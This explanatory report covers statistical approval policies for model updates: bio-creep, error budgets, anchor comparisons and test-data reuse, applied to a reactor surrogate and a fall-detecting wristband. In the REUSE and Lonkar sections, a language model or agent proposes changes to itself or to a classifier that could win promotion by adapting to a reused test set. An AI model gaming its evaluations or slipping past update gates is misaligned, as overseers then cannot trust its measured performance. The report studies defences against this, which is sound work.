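*Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal—Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (Lim, Lee and Bang, 2026) reports tests of a system that applies one set of checks to small updates and another to retrained models. The tests used recordings from a laboratory loop with the main components of a pressurised-water reactor's cooling system. The model uses 60 seconds of readings to forecast the next 10 seconds of 77 quantities, including temperatures, pressures and flow rates.

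The first model was trained on records of normal operation, reduced power and a simulated power failure. It was then tested on two recordings of other conditions. In one, an added heat pipe had changed how heat left the loop. In the other, power and flow followed a schedule that was not in the training records.

The system calculates the mean error across all the forecast channels. It counts 5 or more as a warning and 8 or more as critical. These results trigger two kinds of update:

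| | Bounded fine-tuning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four warnings in a row and at least 16 stored samples | Two critical results in a row, or eight warnings in a row with signs of drift or an outdated model |
| Limit on the change | Moves the new weights 35% of the way back towards the old ones and rejects a large shift in outputs | None of this kind, and the new model can have a different design |
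| Check on the result | 16 recent and older samples | Comparison with the active model over two evaluation windows |
| Wait before the next update | 4 windows, or 12 after a failed attempt | 6 windows |

To replace the active model, a candidate must lower the mean error by at least 0.02. It must also be no worse on five other measures: the share of warnings, two measures of the largest errors, a measure that gives large errors more weight, and the share of forecasts that the system has to cut back to a plausible range. The required gain is only 0.3% of the frozen model's error, so the other five conditions provide most of the protection against a bad replacement.

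The 16-sample check appears to be much weaker. According to the published settings, it rejects a fine-tuned model only if the outputs include invalid numbers or the system clips more than 0.5% of them. It doesn't require the new model to be as accurate as the old one. Even for the faults it can detect, 16 clean samples are compatible with a failure rate of up to 17% in similar situations. The limits on weights and outputs keep each fine-tuning step small, but a small step can still make the model worse.

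It is unclear whether fine-tuned models also have to pass the promotion rule. The text describes them as candidates that must pass every gate, but the published algorithm includes a comparison with the active model only after retraining. All 13 recorded replacements under full agent review brought in a different type of network from the original, which suggests that fine-tuned versions of the original did not go through the same process. If they skipped it, the system had the same weakness as any rule that tests small changes less strictly. A safeguard that would have rolled back a model after persistent critical errors was also switched off in these experiments.

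The researchers compared seven ways of running the system. In some, language-model agents diagnosed errors, proposed updates and could object to promoting a candidate, but the fixed checks determined whether it was promoted.

| Method | Mean error | Share of results with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 7.06 | 56.8% |
| Fixed rules | 6.54 | 46.4% |
| Background refresh of candidates alone | 6.96 | 54.1% |
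| One agent, at selected points | 6.24 | 43.5% |
| One agent, at most decisions | 6.39 | 45.8% |
| Five agents, at selected points | 6.34 | 45.1% |
| Five agents at every step, with background refresh | 5.72 | 35.8% |

The last method reduced the error by 19% compared with the frozen model, and the 95% interval for that difference excluded zero. But the comparison uses only six paired results, from two recordings with three random starting points each, and repeating a run with another starting point does not add a new operating condition. The intervals for the adaptive methods overlapped, so Lim and colleagues do not claim a definite ranking. The results support updating over freezing in these two cases, but do not establish that agent review is better than fixed rules.

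The last method also combined frequent agent review with background refresh, so its lower error cannot be credited to the agents alone. Refresh alone achieved little, so the two may work better together, but six results are too few to tell.

Lim and colleagues also used a large replay set. On 8,343 windows from the original records, the average error fell from 2.91 for the first model to 1.96 for the final models, although it rose on some channels. This is good evidence that the updates did not erase what the first model had learned, but it is not an independent test of accuracy because the final models had trained on data from the same records.

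### What a reviewer should receive

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, survey how companies keep language models up to date. They recommend that every release come with a record that someone else can check. The record should include release criteria, evaluations that are comparable across versions, a log of changes, known regressions, a way to roll back, and who approved the change and why. A model is then released only if the evidence justifies it, rather than automatically when training ends.

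For the wristband, the evidence file could contain the following.

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Change log | Differences in weights, training data, settings and software since the active model and since the anchor, with the reason for each |
| Release criteria | The limits and stopping rules, with proof that the company set them before the tests |
| Paired results | Events that both models got right, that both got wrong and that only one got right, overall and for each group |
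| Size of the test | The number of events, wearers and falls, and the smallest loss that the test could reliably detect |
| Regressions | Every new error on a recorded fall, and a sample of the other new errors |
| Labels | Their source, the share that is missing and any that came from a model |
| Earlier attempts | Failed candidates, and how often the company has used the same test events |
| Live results | Alarm counts from the shadow run and results from each stage of release |
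| Rollback | The version to restore, and the result of a rehearsal on a real wristband |
| Decision | The reviewer's name, the date and any conditions |

Some of this evidence isn't available at the first decision, so a reviewer can approve the first stage of release based on the offline tests and the shadow run, then approve the next stage when the first stage's results arrive. The smallest detectable loss is especially important because, without it, the reviewer can't tell whether "no significant difference" came from a thorough test or one with only 60 events.

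Jiang and colleagues make plausible but untested recommendations. They reviewed public documents on more than 20 language models, but their comparison of current practice did not cover this kind of record-keeping. They also did not measure whether reviewers make better decisions with such a file. Reviewers can miss a problem in a long file, so the company should put the regressions and failed criteria on the first page.

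For local updates, the file should describe the procedure rather than each candidate. It should report the spread of gains and losses across the fleet, how many candidates the wristbands rejected and why, and the full results for the randomly chosen candidates that the company tested on its larger collection of falls. If someone reports a missed fall, the company can check the record stored on that wristband to see which weights it was using.

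## Keeping repeated approvals from making the model worse

Bio-creep is the gradual decline that a series of acceptable changes can cause. The term comes from drug research, where some trials only have to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug becomes the comparison for the next, the drugs on sale can become steadily less effective.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) study bio-creep in software that a manufacturer updates under rules agreed in advance, as in an FDA change control plan. They consider the risk higher for software than for drugs because a company can change software quickly and cheaply.

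### How acceptable changes add up

Under the rule for a single change, a candidate is acceptable if it loses no more than the non-inferiority margin on any measure and is better on at least one. For a fall detector, the measures could be sensitivity (the share of falls that trigger an alarm) and specificity (the share of ordinary movements that don't).

The rule makes sense for one change, since a wearer may accept a tiny loss of sensitivity in return for fewer false alarms. It causes problems when the trade repeats in alternating directions. Suppose the margin is 0.05. The first candidate loses 0.025 of sensitivity and gains 0.0125 of specificity, the next does the reverse, and the pattern continues. Each loss is within the margin, but every two updates lower both sensitivity and specificity by 0.0125.

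| Approvals | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7900 | 0.7900 |
| 1 | 0.7650 | 0.8025 |
| 2 | 0.7775 | 0.7775 |
| 4 | 0.7650 | 0.7650 |
| 8 | 0.7400 | 0.7400 |

Every version is acceptable compared with the one before it, but after eight approvals the detector has lost 0.05 on both measures. Comparing each version with the original would have stopped the series at the second version, which is worse on both measures.

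Repeated approvals can make the model worse without any bad intent. A developer may drop an input to save battery, simplify the model to reduce computation, or overfit to the training data several times in a row.

### Which version to compare with

Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated several approval policies with a margin of 0.05 and repeated each simulation 50 times. In the first simulation, the candidates followed the alternating pattern above for 200 steps. In the second, they improved for 15 steps, then alternately got worse and better for ten steps at a time. In the third, the developer retrained the same kind of model on a growing collection of data, so most candidates were improvements.

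| Policy | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, ups and downs | Average sensitivity, growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every candidate | Not reported | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Compare with the latest version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| Compare with every approved version, under an error budget | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
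| Never change the model | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |

In the steady-decline scenario, the policy that compared each change only with the latest version approved about nine changes, and sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 and specificity from 0.787 to 0.719. The policy with an error budget approved about one change and kept both measures near 0.78. The simulation leaves out the policy of accepting every change because that policy always ended with a useless model.

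Comparing candidates with the original model also prevented most of that loss, but it did badly in the second simulation. The original model had a sensitivity of only 0.697, so once the active model had improved to about 0.80, far worse candidates could still pass. The policy approved more than 40 changes and lost much of the model's improvement.

The wristband company therefore needs to compare each proposed update with both the anchor and the active version. Comparing it with the anchor protects the performance established at the last full review, and comparing it with the active version protects any improvement since then.

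Comparing the newest version with the anchor also makes a slow loss easier to detect. Suppose five shared updates each lower the share of falls detected by 0.4 percentage points. If consecutive versions disagree on 4% of falls, the company would need about 15,000 recorded falls to detect one of these losses reliably. It would need only about 1,500 to detect the total loss of two points, even if the newest version and the anchor disagree on 10% of them.

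### Spending and recovering an error budget

Any test will sometimes approve a bad candidate by chance, and the risk of at least one such approval grows as more bad candidates are tested. If 50 unacceptable candidates each independently have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. An error budget limits this overall risk.

In the simulations, Feng, Emerson and Simon limited the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 steps to 0.2. They count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it. Each new candidate's tests use up part of the 0.2, and that part becomes available again once the tests are outside the window. If a candidate arrives every month and the company divides the 0.2 evenly, each one gets 0.2 / 15, or about 1.3%.

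A candidate has to pass a comparison with every approved version, starting with the oldest, and testing stops at the first failure. The company can run each comparison at the full 1.3% error rate, without dividing it among the comparisons. A bad candidate can be approved only if it passes the first comparison where it really is unacceptable, and the chance of that is at most 1.3%.

Testing at a significance level of 1.3% instead of 5% requires about 50% more data. The paired test that needed 2,500 falls to rule out a one-point loss would need about 3,700, and the fleet would take four and a half months to record them instead of three.

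Another variant of the policy also restores some of the budget when a candidate is proven better than the previous benchmark, the last model proven to be an improvement. Ordinary approvals restore none of it, because otherwise a developer could build up the budget by switching back and forth between two nearly identical models.

Without the window, the company would eventually use up its one budget and be unable to approve anything more. But the window limits the guarantee to 15 steps at a time, so over 200 steps it still allows two or three bad approvals on average. Feng, Emerson and Simon therefore suggest that human experts could do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with the automatic policy handling updates in between.

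A company that checks the results every day needs a test designed for repeated checks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains such tests as a bet against the claim under test, in a game that is fair if the claim is true. Suppose the company bets a stake of 1 against the claim that the candidate is at least as good as the active model. It counts only events on which exactly one model is right. The stake grows by 20% each time the active model is right and shrinks by 20% each time the candidate is. If the two models are equally good, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the company checks.

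In the earlier example, the active model was right on 62 such events and the candidate on 38. The stake is then about 17, so the company has to keep monitoring, although a single planned test would already have found the candidate worse.

### What caution costs

The third simulation is the best argument against strict approval. Accepting every candidate gave an average sensitivity of 0.922, compared with 0.825 under the error budget. Both policies had reached about 0.95 by the end, so the strict policy delayed improvement without lowering final quality, but patients would have used a worse model in the meantime.

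When every candidate improved both measures by four points, average sensitivity over 20 steps was also higher with automatic acceptance (0.790) than under the budget (0.753).

Both simulations favour fast approval. In the third, the developer trained the first model on only 20 examples, and its sensitivity was 0.574, so almost any update helped. A fall detector that has passed a full review has less to gain. The second simulation, where accepting every update ended at 0.711, may better reflect a mature product, but nobody has measured how often real updates improve a model.

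The company could give the first few updates after a release a larger share of the budget, which would reduce the delay for the updates likely to help most. In the fall-detection study by Yasmin and colleagues, the first round of user feedback removed most of the false alarms, and later rounds are unlikely to achieve as much.

### When conditions change

The error budget relies on past comparisons remaining true. In another simulation by Feng, Emerson and Simon, the performance of all models rose and fell in waves, and each candidate was worse than the active model on average. When the waves moved together, the candidates were always worse and the policy rejected almost all of them. When the waves were out of step, a candidate could look better for a while, and the policy approved 0.8 changes on average. Final sensitivity in that case was 0.633, compared with 0.773 for a model that never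 changed.

A wristband could have this problem when the seasons change. A candidate trained in winter, when people wear heavy coats and stay indoors, might beat the active model in February but do worse than it from May onwards. Feng, Emerson and Simon recommend checking that the ranking of models is reasonably stable before using their policies. The company can do this by repeating last season's comparisons on this season's events.

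In 2020, Feng proposed a method for when conditions change. It runs several approval policies at once, from approving every update to approving none, and gives more weight to those whose models have recently made fewer errors. Suppose two policies start with equal weight, and their models have average errors of 0.3 and 0.1 on the latest data. With the learning rate from Feng's simulations, the weights become 42% and 58%. Users see a weighted average of the approved models' answers.

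The method also needs the option to abstain, which means giving no answer and taking a known, fixed penalty. In a hospital, this could mean referring the patient to an expert. If all the models start to fail, the method shifts weight towards abstaining.

Unlike an error budget, this approach guarantees that the expected average error over the whole period stays below the penalty for abstaining plus a margin, provided that conditions change by no more than a set amount from one step to the next. Individual approvals can still be bad. In Feng's simulations the margin was 60% of the penalty for abstaining, so with a penalty of 0.10 the average error could reach 0.16.

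Feng simulated four situations, two with stable data and two with shifting data. No fixed policy was best in all of them, but the combined method with 12 policies matched or beat the best fixed one each time. On ten years of intensive-care records, the error of a model for predicting deaths rose from 0.08 to 0.10 when the model was left unchanged. The combined method's error averaged about 0.08, while accepting every quarterly retraining did slightly better, at 0.075. The records' dates had been shifted at random within a year to protect patients, which would have made any sudden change look more gradual.

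Abstaining is the hard part for a wristband. It could abstain by asking "Did you fall?" and raising the alarm if nobody answers within 30 seconds. This would interrupt the wearer and occasionally raise a false alarm, and the company can measure both. Returning to the anchor doesn't count as abstaining, because the anchor can get worse too, so the harm from using it isn't fixed. Feng's method also needs correct labels for a representative sample at every step, and the wristband doesn't have these for missed falls.

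### Why reused tests favour lucky candidates

Suppose the company tests 20 candidates on the same 100 recorded falls, and each really detects 93% of falls. If their mistakes are independent, the best of them will detect about 97 of the 100 by luck. The company would promote it and report a four-point gain that doesn't exist. The overestimate grows if the developer uses each result to design the next candidate, because the candidates then fit those particular recordings.

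In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, including several FDA co-authors, simulated a developer who repeatedly modifies a model and tests each version on the same 100 examples. The initial model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tested 50 candidates, adjusting one irrelevant weight at a time and continuing in any direction that passed. With an ordinary test for each candidate, the procedure approved at least one worse model in 75% of runs. By the end, the test results indicated that AUROC had improved by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

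In practice the effect can be much smaller. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites researchers who built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that developers had reused for years. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14% on the new ImageNet one, mostly because the new images differed slightly from the old ones rather than because models had adapted to the old test sets. This gives little reassurance to a company with 100 falls, because those test sets contain 10,000 images or more.

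### Fresh data, one-word answers and a limited number of tests

Testing every candidate on fresh data removes this problem. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) did this for AI systems that analyse drug studies and product trials. For each update, they simulated new datasets in which the correct conclusion was known to be "no effect" or "not equivalent", and measured how often the updated system wrongly claimed otherwise.

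Chance errors still add up with fresh data, so the method also caps the total risk and gives each update a smaller share of it than the last. If the permitted lifetime risk is 0.5%, update number r gets about 0.3% / r², and the shares never add up to more than 0.5%, even over an unlimited number of updates. Smaller shares require more test data, but the amount grows slowly. By the paper's formula, the hundredth update needs about two and a half times as much as the first.

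In two examples with ten updates each, systems without this check wrongly claimed an effect in up to 9.8% and 18.3% of cases, against a target of 5%. With the check, the rate never exceeded 4.5%, and the systems kept 82% and 96% of the best valid updates' ability to find real effects. The guarantee covers only the simulated situations, and simulating a bioequivalence study is far easier than simulating how an 80-year-old falls.

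The wristband company gets enough labelled events from its fleet to test every shared candidate on new examples of ordinary movement, but it has to reuse its recorded falls.

A reviewer can reuse test data more safely by restricting what the developer learns from each test. Feng, Pennello and colleagues release only whether the candidate passed, so the test data can influence the next candidate only through earlier passes and failures. Over 15 tests, a developer could reach 32,767 different points in the testing process, depending on the results. A procedure that controls the error across all of these points is valid whatever the developer does.

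Dividing a 10% error budget equally among 32,767 tests would leave 0.0003% for each, so hardly any good candidates could pass. The researchers therefore move a candidate's share of the budget to later tests when it passes. This is safe because a correct approval uses none of the permitted error, and after an incorrect one, the error that the budget covers has already happened. The company must fix the number of tests in advance because the budget has to cover all of them.

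With 800 test examples and 15 tests, the equal division approved two updates on average and recycling approved 4.5. The average rose to 5.5 in a version that also required the developer to write down a default plan for updating the model, because candidates close to the plan needed a smaller correction. Final AUROC was 0.80 in the version with the default plan and 0.75 with the equal division.

A newer method, REUSE, applies the same idea to AI systems that improve themselves. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) let a language model propose up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and tested them all on the same 2,000 examples. They repeated the experiment 30 times.

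| Rule for promotion | Promotions in 30 runs | Promotions that brought no real gain | Final gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score on the test set | About 390 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Ordinary paired test at the 5% level | About 190 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Equal division of the error budget | About 40 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | About 95 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE avoided all the false promotions without losing accuracy. But always taking the highest score led to the same final accuracy, so the 75 false promotions did little lasting harm here. The ordinary paired test removed almost all of them, and with 10,000 test examples it gained slightly more than REUSE. The experiment used one dataset and one measure, so a promotion that damaged anything else would have gone unnoticed. REUSE mainly adds a guarantee against a developer who adapts to the test more effectively than this language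 model did.

Maintaining that guarantee requires larger improvements over time. Suppose the wristband company tests one candidate a month on the same 10,000 events, with 4% disagreement. Under the paper's formula, the smallest improvement that would reliably pass is about 0.6 points in the first month and about 1.2 points by the twelfth, after three promotions. At some stage, collecting new events becomes more practical than reusing the old ones.

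### When the anchor changes

A full review usually ends with a new anchor, and a series of anchors can gradually get worse, just as a series of updates can. If each new anchor is allowed to detect one percentage point fewer falls than the last, and the company replaces the anchor twice a year, the detection rate could drop by ten points in five years even if every anchor passes its review.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a way to limit the losses from repeated approvals in AI agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools. A candidate has to improve on the current version in at least one goal and stay within a margin of a fixed reference on every ability the owner wants to protect. Replacing the reference requires a bridge test, which compares the new reference directly with the old one. The method then adds up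 the possible losses along the whole chain of references. Lonkar has tested the statistics in a simulation but not on a real agent.

The wristband company can use the same bookkeeping and add a fixed minimum, such as detecting 90% of falls. It should also keep the first anchor and run it on the same recordings as each new anchor. After a change of sensor, the first anchor may no longer be able to process the new recordings, leaving the fixed minimum as the only protection.

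### A schedule for the wristbands

The schedule below puts these methods together. As with the earlier policies, the numbers are invented and would need trials.

| When | What the company or wristband checks | Compared with | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every local update | The limits on the update, 100 recorded falls and the wearer's newest events | The anchor for falls, the active version for false alarms | The wristband discards the candidate |
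| Every month | Pooled results from the fleet, and 50 sampled candidates on a larger collection of falls | The anchor | The company suspends local updates |
| Every shared candidate | Fresh events from the fleet, and a sealed set of falls | The active version and the anchor | The company doesn't release it |
| Every full review | The whole model, the local update procedure and all changes since the last review | The anchor, the first anchor and the fixed minimum | The old anchor stays in use and local updates stop |

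Developers see every score for the 100 falls on the wristbands, but for the separate sealed set they learn only whether a candidate passed. After 15 tests, the company moves the sealed recordings into the training data and seals new ones.

A full review takes place as soon as any of these conditions is met:

- Six months have passed since the last one.
- The fleet's average score on the recorded falls is 0.03 below the anchor's, or a tenth of the wristbands have reached the 1% distance limit.
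- The company has released five shared changes under light review, such as replacement sensors.

The date matters even if the company changes nothing. In one of the unaltered clinical systems that Kopanitsa followed, predicted risks had drifted noticeably from actual ones within six months. Local updates also expire after six months, so no wristband keeps one for longer than the interval between reviews.

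The drift condition detects faster decline. It uses average scores rather than a count of missed falls because the scores start to drop before the wristband misses any of the recorded falls.

The limit on the number of changes between reviews guards against losses too small for either measurement to detect. If the company's tests can miss a loss of 0.4 points, five changes could add up to an undetected loss of two points. A company with better tests could allow more changes between reviews, and one with fewer recorded falls should allow fewer.

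If the reviewers are late, the wristbands should stop making local updates and return to the anchor as their existing changes expire. The wearers would again get some of the false alarms that the updates had removed, which gives the company a reason to hold the review on time.
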